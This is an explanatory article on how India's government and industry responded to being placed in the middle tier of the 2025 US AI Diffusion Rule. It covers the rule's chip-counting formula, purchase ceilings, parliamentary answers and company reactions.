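# India's reaction to its second-tier placement under the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

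## What the rule allowed India to buy

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation of January 2025 that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Eighteen close US partners could buy with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargo could buy almost none. India was in the large middle group, whose members could buy up to fixed ceilings. The Biden administration issued the rule a week before it left office, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before exporters had to comply, so the ceilings never restricted an Indian buyer. For four months, however, Indian ministers, companies and analysts had to deal with the rule as written, and some of the figures in circulation were wrong.

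### Chips, licences and country groups

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform very large numbers of multiplications in parallel. The best known in early 2025 were the H100 and the newer B200, both from the American company Nvidia. Developers need these chips to train an AI model, which means feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers, called "weights", until its output becomes useful. They also need the chips to run the finished model for customers. Training one of the largest models takes thousands of chips working together for months. A government that can limit chip sales can therefore limit who builds those models, at least while buyers have no good alternative supplier.

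An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS first restricted advanced AI chips for China in October 2022 and added other countries of concern, but not India, a year later. The AI Diffusion Rule changed India's position by requiring a licence for every destination and then granting exemptions and quotas. It also covered chips made abroad with US technology, so a buyer could not avoid it by ordering from a factory outside the United States.

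In the text of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that advanced models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. It wanted to keep both the models and the means of making them from arms-embargoed countries. It pointed to Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries elsewhere. Even a sale to a harmless buyer could therefore be a worry, because of where the chips might go next. The bureau also wanted, for commercial as much as military reasons, to preserve the US lead in AI and keep the largest clusters of chips in places that Washington considered safe.

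The first group comprised Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said these places had measures to stop the diversion of advanced technology, and that their companies could be expected to use AI in ways that served common security interests. It gave no country-by-country reasons for leaving others out. The third group was Macau and the countries under US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The second group contained all the remaining countries, including India, Singapore and Yemen. It had about 120 members, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

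The rule ranked countries in three groups, but the usual names for them, "first tier", "second tier" and "third tier", come from commentary. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's note from the week after the release, already used them. BIS defined the groups by lists and by exclusion, and the word "tier" appears in the rule only in an unrelated reporting requirement for computers.

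The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 13 January 2025, and it took legal effect that day. The Federal Register published it on 15 January. Exporters had 120 days from publication, until 15 May, to comply, and a year to meet some of the data-centre security requirements (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Public comments were also due on 15 May, which gave foreign governments and companies four months to argue for changes. Before that date, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

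### How the rule counted chips

BIS did not write its caps as numbers of chips. It used total processing performance (TPP), a measure that gives more weight to a faster chip. The technical notes to export classification 3A090, the entry in the US control list that covers AI chips, define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second. The formula doubles this because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that works at several bit lengths is assigned the highest TPP it reaches at any of them.

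An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. The cap that attracted most attention in India, the allocation for the country as a whole, was 790,000,000 TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

Under the same allocation, India could have bought fewer of the newer chips. In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?*, a note for the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, Sahu and Rao (2025) put the total processing performance of a B200 at about 2.2 times that of an H100. At that ratio, the allocation came to about 22,700 B200s. Their worked example, in which 43,500 B200s replace 100,000 H100s, implies a slightly higher ratio and a total of about 21,700. "H100-equivalent" is a safer unit than "chip" because the same computing power can come from different numbers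 of chips.

A much lower figure came from the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a research institute in New Delhi. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief of February 2025, suggested that the allocation might amount to only about 24,950 H100s. The difference turns on sparsity. Many of the numbers inside an AI model are zeros or can be treated as zeros, and a chip that skips them gets through the work faster. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity, double the ordinary "dense" figure. MP-IDSA noted that BIS wanted the highest speed that the manufacturer claims, took this to mean the figure with sparsity, and calculated:

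1,979 × 16 = 31,664, and 790,000,000 ÷ 31,664 ≈ 24,950.

MP-IDSA offered this as a second possible reading, alongside the dense calculation by Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and concluded that the rule was ambiguous. But the rule was clear on this point. The instruction about the highest claimed speed is in the second technical note to 3A090, while the third note covers chips that handle both sparse and dense data. For those chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security specified the values for dense matrices, "without sparsity". RAND's figure of just under 50,000 is therefore correct. MP-IDSA had a stronger case when it noted another discrepancy, that an article in the magazine *The Diplomat* had given the cap as about 50,000 A100s. The A100 is an older and weaker Nvidia chip, so 790,000,000 TPP would have covered far more of them.

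A lot of hardware did not count toward the rule's limits. The worldwide licence requirement applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and unusually high performance for their area. India could import weaker chips without limit. A separate exception covered gaming cards and other products not meant for data centres, even powerful ones.

### The routes open to an Indian buyer

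Five routes led to the controlled chips, and most of them had separate ceilings that did not draw on one another.

The country allocation was the default route. A US exporter would apply for a licence to sell to an Indian customer, with a purchase order attached, and BIS would presume approval until the total licensed for India reached 790 million TPP. After that it would refuse. The limit covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole and applied to the installed base, so chips that broke down or left the country would free up room. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, but those exported after 13 January 2025 did, even though compliance began only in May. Sahu and Rao describe the queue as first come, first served, so one large order could have used up much of what other Indian companies hoped to buy.

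BIS could raise India's allocation by up to 100%, to about 99,700 H100-equivalents, if the Indian government gave assurances about protecting the chips and the United States found them adequate. The rule's list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when the rule was published.

Buyers needed no licence for small orders. Each customer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, and Covington confirms that these purchases did not count against the country allocation. To close loopholes, BIS defined the customer as the ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not multiply its quota through subsidiaries, and excluded sales through distributors. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the exporter had to pass the certificate on to BIS. The rule did not cap the number of customers, so twenty unrelated Indian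 companies could together have imported about 34,000 H100-equivalents a year, though none could have built a large training cluster with its share.

The rule allowed the largest purchases by companies with national validated end user (NVEU) status, which BIS had vetted in advance to run data centres in one particular country. Indian companies could apply, as could foreign companies that wanted to build in India. Each company's cumulative ceiling rose every quarter, from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027. In H100-equivalents, the ceiling was about 100,000 at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Two approved companies in India could therefore have held about 640,000 between them by 2027, on top of the country allocation. For comparison, Sahu and Rao cite xAI's Colossus cluster, which had 100,000 H100s and was, by their account, the world's largest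 publicly known cluster at the time.

BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would require in each period and set the ceiling about twelve months, or one generation, behind. An approved company in India could grow quickly, but the rule was designed to make it trail the leaders.

Approval came with a long list of conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security required:

- data-centre security at the level of FedRAMP High, a demanding US standard for government cloud services;
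- a supply chain free of advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in arms-embargoed countries, China above all;
- twice-yearly reports on the chips, including a list of current customers, and access for US inspectors to records on site;
- no training of the very largest models, those above 10²⁶ operations, without separate permission.

The rule is inconsistent about whether the Indian government also had to take part. In one passage, the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before it approves a company. The guidelines at the back make an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility for companies from second-tier countries, and add that approval may lapse if either government ends the arrangement. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that any company would be approved without such an arrangement. If they were right, no Indian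 company could have qualified for the most generous numbers in the rule without diplomacy between the two governments.

A fourth route was the general validated end user programme, which dates from 2007 and which BIS kept open only to China and India. According to MP-IDSA, India could use it for civilian and some military purposes, while China could use it only for civilian ones. BIS set no TPP ceiling for it in the rule and did not explain how it fitted with the new caps. Indian companies seem unlikely to plan data centres around this route, and Sahu and Rao doubted that it still mattered after India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods.

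The last route was to rent computing power from American cloud companies. A company with its headquarters in the first tier could apply for universal validated end user (UVEU) status and then build data centres in most of the world without a new authorisation for each country. Indian companies could not apply. A UVEU could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the first tier and no more than 7% in any single country there, and an American one had to keep at least half in the United States. Chips that a UVEU placed in India did not count against India's allocation either. A cloud company with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put 70,000 of them in India, more than that entire allocation. Indian customers could have rented them, but the American company would have owned them and been responsible to BIS for their use.

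| Route | Ceiling in TPP | H100-equivalents | The ceiling applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | 790,000,000 for 2025–2027 | about 49,900; 99,700 if doubled | all licensed sales to India together |
| Small orders | 26,900,000 a year | about 1,700 a year | each customer |
| NVEU | 1,582,500,000 at the end of 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | about 100,000, rising to 320,000 | each approved company in India |
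| General validated end user | none stated | none stated | each approved company |
| UVEU | 7% of the company's own total | depends on the company | each approved first-tier company |

The rule also restricted the weights of the most powerful closed models, and BIS would normally have refused to license their export to a company headquartered in India. The rule placed no new limits on models with published weights or on using American models over the internet.

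### The caps beside Indian plans

India's public holdings of AI chips were small in comparison. The main government programme is the IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, which among other things subsidises access to GPUs for Indian researchers and start-ups. Its original target was 10,000 GPUs, and by February 2025 companies had offered it 18,693. If each GPU is counted as one H100, the target would have taken up about 20% of the country allocation and the offers about 37%. These shares would be lower if any of the chips reached India before 2025 or came in as small orders. Under MP-IDSA's reading, which was mistaken about sparsity, the same offers would have used up three quarters of the allocation.

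The mission was only part of Indian demand, since private companies also buy chips, and it might have kept growing after nearly doubling its target within a year. But the public plans of early 2025 fitted within the cap, even without an agreement between the governments or an approved company.

Some Indian reports gave the country allocation as 50,000 chips "annually", which makes 150,000 over three years, three times the true figure. The mistake is understandable, because BIS's introduction to the rule describes adding up the licences for each country "in a given calendar year". According to the binding text, however, the count runs cumulatively from 2025. Sahu and Rao pointed out that the allocation did not refresh each year and was not the only route to buying chips.

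An Indian company could buy up to 1,700 chips without a licence. To buy more, it could apply for a share of the country allocation, or for NVEU status, with a ceiling almost sixty times as high by the end of 2025. Other reports mistakenly presented 1,700 chips as the limit for every Indian company.

In a third version, all Indian firms together could buy at most 100,000 chips. Two separate limits in the rule work out to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, one for a country after its allocation is doubled and one for a single approved company at the end of 2025. Anyone who confused the two would have mistaken one company's quota for the whole country's.

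The first error made the rule look more generous than it was, while the other two made it look far harsher. On paper, an Indian company could build a cluster of international size with Washington's approval, but a reader who believed those two errors would have concluded that none ever could.

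## The Indian government's response

In the month after the rule's release, Indian officials treated it as a problem to settle privately with Washington. Most of those who said so spoke anonymously. Ministers speaking on the record talked mainly about Indian chips and programmes, and their written answers to Parliament in February did not mention the rule.

### The first briefings

BIS released the rule on a Monday, and by Thursday, 16 January, officials in New Delhi were speaking anonymously to reporters. *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025), a Press Trust of India (PTI) story, reported that the ministries studying the rule included the commerce and industry ministry and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs the IndiaAI Mission. It quoted only one sentence from the officials: "We are evaluating the impact". A day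 later, the Financial Express story *Govt looking at impact of US curbs on AI chip export* (2025) reported the same news from a "senior official" who had also spoken on Thursday. Both reports may well come from a single briefing, in which case they do little to corroborate each other.

Both also called the rule a US "proposal", although it was already legally in effect. The word may have come from the officials or from the reporters, but it fits how the government went on to treat the rule, as something Washington could still change.

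Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, said little more on the record. He told the newspaper Business Standard that the government was consulting on the matter.

An official who spoke anonymously to the Economic Times gave the fullest statement of India's plans. *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?*, in Outlook Business, reports that the official called the rule "not an immediate crisis" but said India should raise it. The official said that India had the iCET framework and "we will address it through that channel". Outlook Business added that MeitY had already given its analysis and concerns to the office of Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser. The government therefore had an assessment and objections within days, but did not publish them.

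iCET, the US-India initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, was the obvious place to take such a complaint. The two countries' national security advisers ran it themselves. According to the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025), Doval and his American counterpart, Jake Sullivan, launched it in 2022 at the direction of Biden and Modi. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with National Security Advisor* (2025) described a regular high-level dialogue between the two men. Sullivan had been in New Delhi on 6 January, a week before the release, and had met Doval, Modi and the external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar. If Sullivan warned them of what was coming, that would help to explain why Indian officials settled on a private route so quickly, but this is conjecture.

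Sullivan left office with Biden on 20 January, so an Indian complaint sent through iCET would reach a new American adviser in an administration that had not created the initiative and had no obligation to keep it.

Agarwal (2025), in *Modi Government Will Discuss AI Chip Export Curbs with Trump Soon*, wrote on 20 January that India would raise its concerns with the new Trump administration, and that Indian officials thought the limits manageable for a year or two. The article is a weak source because it puts India in the third category of countries rather than the second, and counts twenty unrestricted countries instead of eighteen. However, it agrees with the Economic Times official that the government felt little urgency.

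Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY and the head of the IndiaAI Mission, spoke of talks in an interview that Grover published as *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*, a headline attributed to Singh. The interview is undated, but its introduction refers to the mission's datasets platform as "upcoming", and MeitY launched that platform in early March 2025, so Singh probably spoke between mid-January and the end of February. The interview attributes to a named official what the Economic Times had only from an anonymous source, that India had a complaint and was pursuing it directly with the US.

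### Vaishnaw at Davos and the GPU tender

At the World Economic Forum in Davos the following week, Vaishnaw told CNBC-TV18 that India was exploring a GPU of its own within three to five years. Storyboard18, a business news site, reported that he also spoke of 25 Indian-designed chipsets and of moving from 28-nanometre manufacturing, the focus of India's semiconductor programme, to the more advanced 14-nanometre process. Agarwal presented the Indian GPU as a response to the US restrictions and reported talks with the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a state research body. In Storyboard18's account, Vaishnaw did not link the GPU to the restrictions.

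An Indian GPU would have come too late to remedy the rule's effects. Three to five years from January 2025 meant 2028 to 2030, after the period of the country allocation. A 14-nanometre process also could not have produced anything close to Nvidia's H100, which is made on a process several generations newer. Vaishnaw was describing a long-term industrial policy that the government would have wanted anyway, and the rule was at most another argument for it.

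On 30 January 2025, the IT minister announced that ten companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, had offered more than 18,000 GPUs for the IndiaAI Mission, nearly twice the target. The government would pay up to 40% of the cost for eligible users (MeitY, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, 2025). MeitY had invited the bids on 16 August 2024, five months before the rule, and opened the financial offers on 22 January 2025. This timeline suggests that the announcement was not a show of defiance, although it came seventeen days after the rule.

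American companies (Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon) designed every chip on the ministry's hardware list. The ministry was signing up suppliers for 36 months, with an option of 12 more, and let them add new GPUs during that time. The 36 months would have run slightly past the end of the rule's three-year allocation. In the same month that Vaishnaw spoke of an Indian GPU, his ministry was organising its main computing programme around American chips for at least three years. It gave no sign in the press release that it expected trouble getting them.

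### Answers in Parliament

Indian ministers must answer written questions from members of Parliament, and these answers are the most formal record of what the government was willing to say. Two answers from MeitY, both dated 7 February, went to Kartikeya Sharma, a member of the upper house.

In the first, MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), Vaishnaw answered a question about India's AI hardware and the delivery schedule for the mission's 10,000 GPUs. He did not mention the US cap on GPU sales, though it would seem relevant to the schedule. He reported that bidders had offered 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were installed and ready for use. Other companies, which had failed the technical evaluation, had additional GPUs.

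The installed figure changes the comparison with the country allocation, which left out chips exported before 2025. Most of the installed machines must have reached India before the rule, since the bidders could hardly have imported many in the weeks between its release and the answer. That leaves

18,693 − 14,461 = 4,232

Even if all the GPUs still to be installed were H100s and counted toward the country allocation, they would have used about 8% of it.

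Sharma's other question asked how the government would build "sovereign" AI and reduce dependence on foreign technology. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, replied in MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025) with a list of programmes and budgets. The IndiaAI Mission had ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million) over five years, 44% of it for computing capacity. BharatGen, a project to build multilingual models at several of the Indian Institutes of Technology, had ₹235 crore. Prasada did not cite the US rule as a reason for self-reliance, though the question gave him an opportunity to do so.

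The foreign ministry answered a question from Sanjay Kumar Jha, another upper-house member, on 13 February, the day Modi met Trump in Washington and the two announced TRUST, a new technology initiative. Jha had asked how India was placing itself amid US-Chinese competition and whether it wanted closer technological work with the United States. In the Ministry of External Affairs' *India's Position Amongst Global Technological Competitors* (2025), the junior minister Kirti Vardhan Singh called this competition an "opportunity" for India and praised iCET. He listed "addressing regulatory restrictions" among iCET's aims, in fields that included AI and high-performance computing. Of the three answers, this one comes closest to addressing the rule, but not very close, because Singh was summarising the partnership of "recent years", most of which preceded January 2025.

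None of these members had asked about the US chip rule, and Indian ministries often answer questions on technology by listing their own schemes, so the ministers' silence on the rule in February is only modest evidence that they wanted to avoid it. Vaishnaw's hardware answer and the foreign ministry's answer were also replies to "starred" questions, which allow oral follow-ups in the chamber. The written texts do not include any follow-ups, and a member may have raised the rule in one.

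In March, two opposition members of the lower house, Praniti Shinde and Kalyan Kale, asked whether the government had assessed how the US restrictions would affect India's AI development, its access to GPUs and their price, and if not, why not. Prasada's reply of 12 March, MeitY's *एआई चिपों पर अमरीकी निर्यात प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* (2025) ("Effect of US export restrictions on AI chips"), gave a single response to all six parts of the question. He described the IndiaAI Mission, subsidies for chip factories and India's role in international AI bodies, but did not say whether an assessment existed. Officials had told PTI two months earlier that they were making one. The question was direct, so its wording does not easily explain the omission.

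After the rule was withdrawn, Asaduddin Owaisi, also of the opposition, raised the matter again, asking whether India had approached the United States to be moved out of the second tier or exempted. Prasada replied on 23 July in MeitY's *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात पर अमेरिकी निबंधनों का प्रभाव* (2025), on the effect of US restrictions on AI hardware exports. He gave the dates on which the United States issued and cancelled the rule, then turned to Indian programmes. He neither confirmed nor denied an approach, although Abhishek Singh had apparently spoken of talks months before, and the rule had been withdrawn ten weeks earlier, so admitting to an approach could no longer have harmed a negotiation over it.

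### Whether India protested in public

The written record of these weeks contains no public protest by the foreign ministry or by Jaishankar, but there may still have been one. The ministry's spokesman takes questions from journalists every week, and a remark made there would not appear in an answer to Parliament.

Pahwa (2025), in *When it comes to tech, we are going to see a very*, quoted Jaishankar as expecting a "very strong national security filter" on semiconductors and AI, and as adding that more powerful countries would be better able to shape the resulting relationships. A repost is dated 01.04.2025, which could mean 1 April or 4 January. If it means 4 January, he spoke before the rule came out. He did not name the rule, and he sounds more like he is describing a reality than complaining about it.

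India could also have objected formally by submitting a public comment on the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security had 67 comments on its docket by mid-May, but the Federal Register entry does not name the commenters, so it does not show whether the Indian government was among them. If it was not, that would mean little, because a government with direct access to the White House has better ways to make its views known.

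### Reasons for the restraint

The simplest explanation for the mild tone is that the caps far exceeded what the government was buying. The official who saw no immediate crisis was right about the public programme, which had perhaps 4,000 chips still to install. Sahu and Rao also judged the mission's plans to be well below the rule's thresholds. In *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties*, Hsiao reported an industry estimate of about 25,000 advanced GPUs for the country as a whole, half the number that the country allocation would have added.

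Private companies had much larger plans. Outlook Business pointed to a one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance and Nvidia planned at Jamnagar in Gujarat. If each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a gigawatt would run some 670,000 of them, thirteen times the country allocation and twice what a single approved company could have held in 2027. Low holdings therefore explain why officials felt no panic about the next year or two, but not why a government with large long-term plans kept the concerns MeitY had already written up for Doval out of public view.

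The timing helps explain why India did not attack the rule publicly. The Biden administration had one week left when it issued the rule, and compliance was four months away. On 16 January, PTI reported that the president of an Indian semiconductor industry body had said Trump could amend the rule in the meantime. A public attack on Biden's officials would have achieved nothing, and an attack after 20 January might have pushed Trump's officials into defending a policy they had not chosen. Modi spoke to Trump by telephone on 27 January, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *India-US Bilateral Relations* (2025), and was in Washington two and a half weeks later. Still, the delay could as easily have been a reason to speak up. Nvidia publicly called the rule a "sweeping overreach", and Oracle had attacked it even before its release, because the decision was still open.

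The government may also have been reluctant to alarm investors. Vaishnaw was promoting India's chip industry at Davos while his ministry was opening bids from data-centre companies, and warning of a GPU shortage that week would have undercut both efforts. But no official gave this as a reason, even anonymously, and the only evidence for it is the timing.

The evidence is strongest for the private channel. An official named iCET as the route, Outlook Business reported that the analysis had gone to Doval's office, and Abhishek Singh's interview also supports this account. A public dispute could have harmed India's other business with Washington, including the removal of Indian nuclear bodies from the US Entity List, which BIS carried out in the same week as the rule. Indian officials could also speak directly to the people able to change India's position. They did not disclose what they asked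 for, including whether they wanted a higher cap or a place in the first tier.

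## The response of Indian industry

Indian companies spoke about the rule more openly than their government did. A trade association responded within three days of the rule's release, and executives of listed companies took investors' questions the following week. Most expected little harm in the near term, but they disagreed about what would happen once Indian companies tried to build at the scale of their American competitors.

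### The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association

The fullest response came from Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association (IESA), a trade body. In a statement published in Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls*, Chandak said the controls "may not significantly impact India" in the short term. He was more worried about uncertainty over licences and trade negotiations, and he thought the quantity cap would eventually hinder any Indian conglomerate that wanted to expand.

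Chandak was most concerned about data centres that need several hundred thousand GPUs. He said in CIO Insider's *India's AI hardware plans Could be Challenged by Planned Ban on Exporting* (2025) that their owners might have to delay them or scale them down, and that global companies would gain an advantage over Indian ones. Smaller installations could still support experiments and some model development. The rule's limits support his concern, since even a company with national validated end user (NVEU) status could not have held 300,000 H100-equivalents before 2027.

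Few Indian companies could have afforded to reach that limit. Digital Terminal valued 1,700 GPUs at $40 million to $50 million, or roughly $23,500 to $29,400 each. At those prices, an approved company would have had to spend $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion on chips to reach its end-of-2025 limit. That is more than four times what the IndiaAI Mission had budgeted for computing over five years.

Chandak also thought India was well placed to obtain NVEU approvals. He argued that it neither makes nor re-exports advanced computing chips, and that Nvidia and AMD have large design centres there whose managers support the country. The re-export argument was stronger because it addressed BIS's worry about diversion, but Washington had some reason to doubt it. Hsiao cited Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, who pointed to reports alleging that Indian companies had supported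 Russia during the war in Ukraine. Jones was also concerned about India's regulation of sensitive technology. Even a good record might not have been enough without an arrangement between the two governments.

He sounded less relaxed in India Seatrade News' *US tightens chip exports*, where he called the policy a "double-edged sword" and said the limit "would soon become a deterrent". He treated the NVEU ceilings as quotas for India as a whole, which several expanding companies could together soon use up. Part of his alarm may have come from confusing company limits with country limits, as some of the press also did.

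Chandak said that Indian stakeholders had already made one representation to MeitY, but he did not say which stakeholders or what they had asked for. It is unclear whether the representation influenced the concerns that the ministry took to Doval's office.

### Data-centre and cloud operators

Companies that rent out computing power had a more direct interest in the caps because they buy GPUs in bulk for their data centres, though their exposure varied widely. Outlook Business reported that Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E Networks could fall behind American competitors, and that Reliance Industries might run into difficulty with its recent orders.

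E2E Networks, a cloud company based in New Delhi, had nearly 700 H100s, 256 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and about 700 other GPUs. An investor asked its managing director, Tarun Dua, about the rule on a call on 22 January. According to the transcript published by E2E Networks (2025), Dua saw no immediate impact. He said the rule would not take effect for more than a quarter and that India was not yet reaching its limits. He knew that orders of up to 1,700 GPUs did not count towards the country total, although he admitted the company had not fully studied the exceptions. He suggested assessing the impact over about two years.

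Falling demand was a more pressing problem for E2E that quarter. Its revenue had fallen 12.6% from the previous quarter because large customers had finished training their models, and some of its H100s and H200s were idle. The company was expanding its data-centre capacity from 4.2 to about 10.2 megawatts, enough for some 6,800 H100s if each needs 1.5 kilowatts. It could have imported 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, more than its entire stock of H100s and H200s, but it would have needed a licence to fill the new space within a year.

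Tata Communications was only entering the market. Its managing director, A.S. Lakshminarayanan, told investors on 22 January that the company had put its GPU rental service on general sale the week before. AlphaStreet's *Tata Communications Limited (TATACOMM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records no mention of the rule in his opening remarks or in his answer to an analyst who asked how soon orders for the AI cloud would come. Like Dua, Lakshminarayanan was more concerned with finding customers than with obtaining chips. He expected most businesses to go on experimenting for some time and the first heavy users to be companies that build models.

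Yotta, a data-centre company in Mumbai, was larger. NVIDIA's *Yotta CEO Sunil Gupta on Supercharging India's Fast-Growing AI Market* said Yotta's cloud service had more than 16,000 H100s. This was probably planned rather than installed capacity, because Gupta said in February 2026 that Yotta had deployed nearly 10,000 GPUs over the previous two years (Padmanabhan 2026, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*). Even the higher figure was about a third of the country allocation.

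Yotta also depended on customers abroad. Before the rule, Gupta had said that foreign companies used about 75% of its H100s, according to telecomlive's *Only 25% of Yotta’s GPUs used by Indian firms*. He attributed this to the West's more advanced AI industry. Under NVEU status, Yotta would have had to give BIS a list of these customers twice a year. Its figures also suggest that some of the chips kept out of India would not have gone to Indian developers.

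Reliance was the exception. Reports of the capacity of its planned data centre at Jamnagar ranged from one gigawatt to three, the figure given in domain-b's *Reliance, Nvidia collaborate to set up world's largest data centre in Jamnagar* (2025). No route open to an Indian company would have covered a data centre of either size by 2027, except perhaps the old general validated end user programme.

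| Company | Chips or data-centre capacity | Approximate number of H100s | Compared with the country allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E Networks, January 2025 | H100s and H200s in use or available | 950 | 2% |
| E2E Networks, after expansion | 10.2 megawatts | 6,800 | 14% |
| Yotta, February 2026 | nearly 10,000 GPUs | 10,000, if all were H100s | 20% |
| Reliance, lower report | 1 gigawatt | 670,000 | 13 times |
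| Reliance, higher report | 3 gigawatts | 2,000,000 | 40 times |

The table probably understates the problem for Reliance, because BIS counted computing power and the company planned to use Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which do more computing with the same electricity. However, companies often announce data centres far larger than those they build in the first few years. Sajai Singh, a lawyer at the Indian firm JSA, told reporters that a shortage could hold back Reliance's expansion even if its subsidiary Jio obtained its first GPUs. Hsiao reported that Singh also expected licensing to add paperwork, cost and delay. Reliance does not appear to have criticised the rule in public.

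Netweb Technologies, which builds servers and supercomputers around Nvidia's chips, gave the most confident response. AI systems brought in 14.7% of its operating revenue in the nine months to December 2024, and that part of the business had more than doubled in a year. On a call on 20 January (Netweb Technologies, 2025), an investor asked about a limit of "50,000 GPUs per year", although the allocation covered three years. The sales chief, Hirdey Vikram, replied that such restrictions were aimed largely at other countries and that contacts between governments would prevent any problem. The chairman, Sanjay Lodha, said that the United States only wanted to stop chips from reaching countries it distrusted. He told another investor, who had asked about short-term or long-term risk, that there was "no risk at all".

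That was too strong, because the caps applied to India even when the buyer was a bank or a ministry with no connection to China. BIS had also excluded sales through distributors from the small-order exemption, which might have mattered to a company that resells Nvidia's chips inside its own servers. Lodha and Vikram were talking to shareholders and had a strong incentive to reassure them. Dua had the same incentive, but he gave reasons that investors could check against the rule.

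### The fall in Netweb's shares

BIS released the rule in the American morning, after Indian markets had closed, so Indian investors could first react on 14 January. The sharpest fall among companies with an obvious interest in the rule, Netweb's, came later. Gupta (2025), in *Netweb Share Price Hit Lower Circuit of 10% on Jan 28*, reported that Netweb had lost about half its value in eight consecutive trading sessions. Counting back from 28 January, the slide began on 17 January, the fourth session after the release.

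Gupta, writing for a stockbroker's website, attributed the fall to a worldwide sell-off in AI shares. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model that seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. But six of Netweb's eight losing sessions came before that day, so Nvidia's crash cannot explain the whole decline. *Chips, Stargate, DeepSeek keep Indian AI cos on edge* (Das, 2025) reported a 48% fall in two weeks. Its headline named the chip restrictions alongside DeepSeek and Stargate, an American data-centre venture that Trump had announced on 21 January.

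The rule may therefore have contributed, and the questions on Netweb's call show that shareholders were thinking about it, but its effect cannot be separated from those of the other factors. The shares rose by 10% on 29 January, just after Netweb issued a note presenting DeepSeek as an opportunity (Mudgill, 2025, *3 reasons why Netweb Technologies shares surged 10% today*). Netweb argued that platforms like DeepSeek suited local governments and businesses and would encourage similar ones in India.

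### American allies and competitors

American technology companies attacked the rule much more fiercely than Indian ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, usually stayed out of politics and had declined to criticise new US chip controls in December, according to Fortune (2025). In January, however, Nvidia's vice-president Ned Finkle called the rule a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret. Oracle warned that it would hand most of the world's AI and GPU market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar argument about China and listed India among America's friends in the second tier, according to The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules*.

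Nvidia's interests were close to those of its Indian customers. It wanted to sell as many chips as Reliance, Yotta and E2E wanted to buy, and also earned money from software that ran on the chips. NVIDIA's *Open for AI* describes how Yotta offered its customers Nvidia's programs for building and running AI applications. A cap on Yotta's hardware would also have limited this software business.

Microsoft and Oracle were in a different position, because they rent out computing power themselves. The 7% limit on companies with universal validated end user (UVEU) status might have helped local operators by keeping some American capacity out of the market, but a company with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could still have placed 70,000 in India, nearly three times the industry's estimate for the whole country. Local operators such as E2E and Yotta would have had to apply for anything beyond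 a small order.

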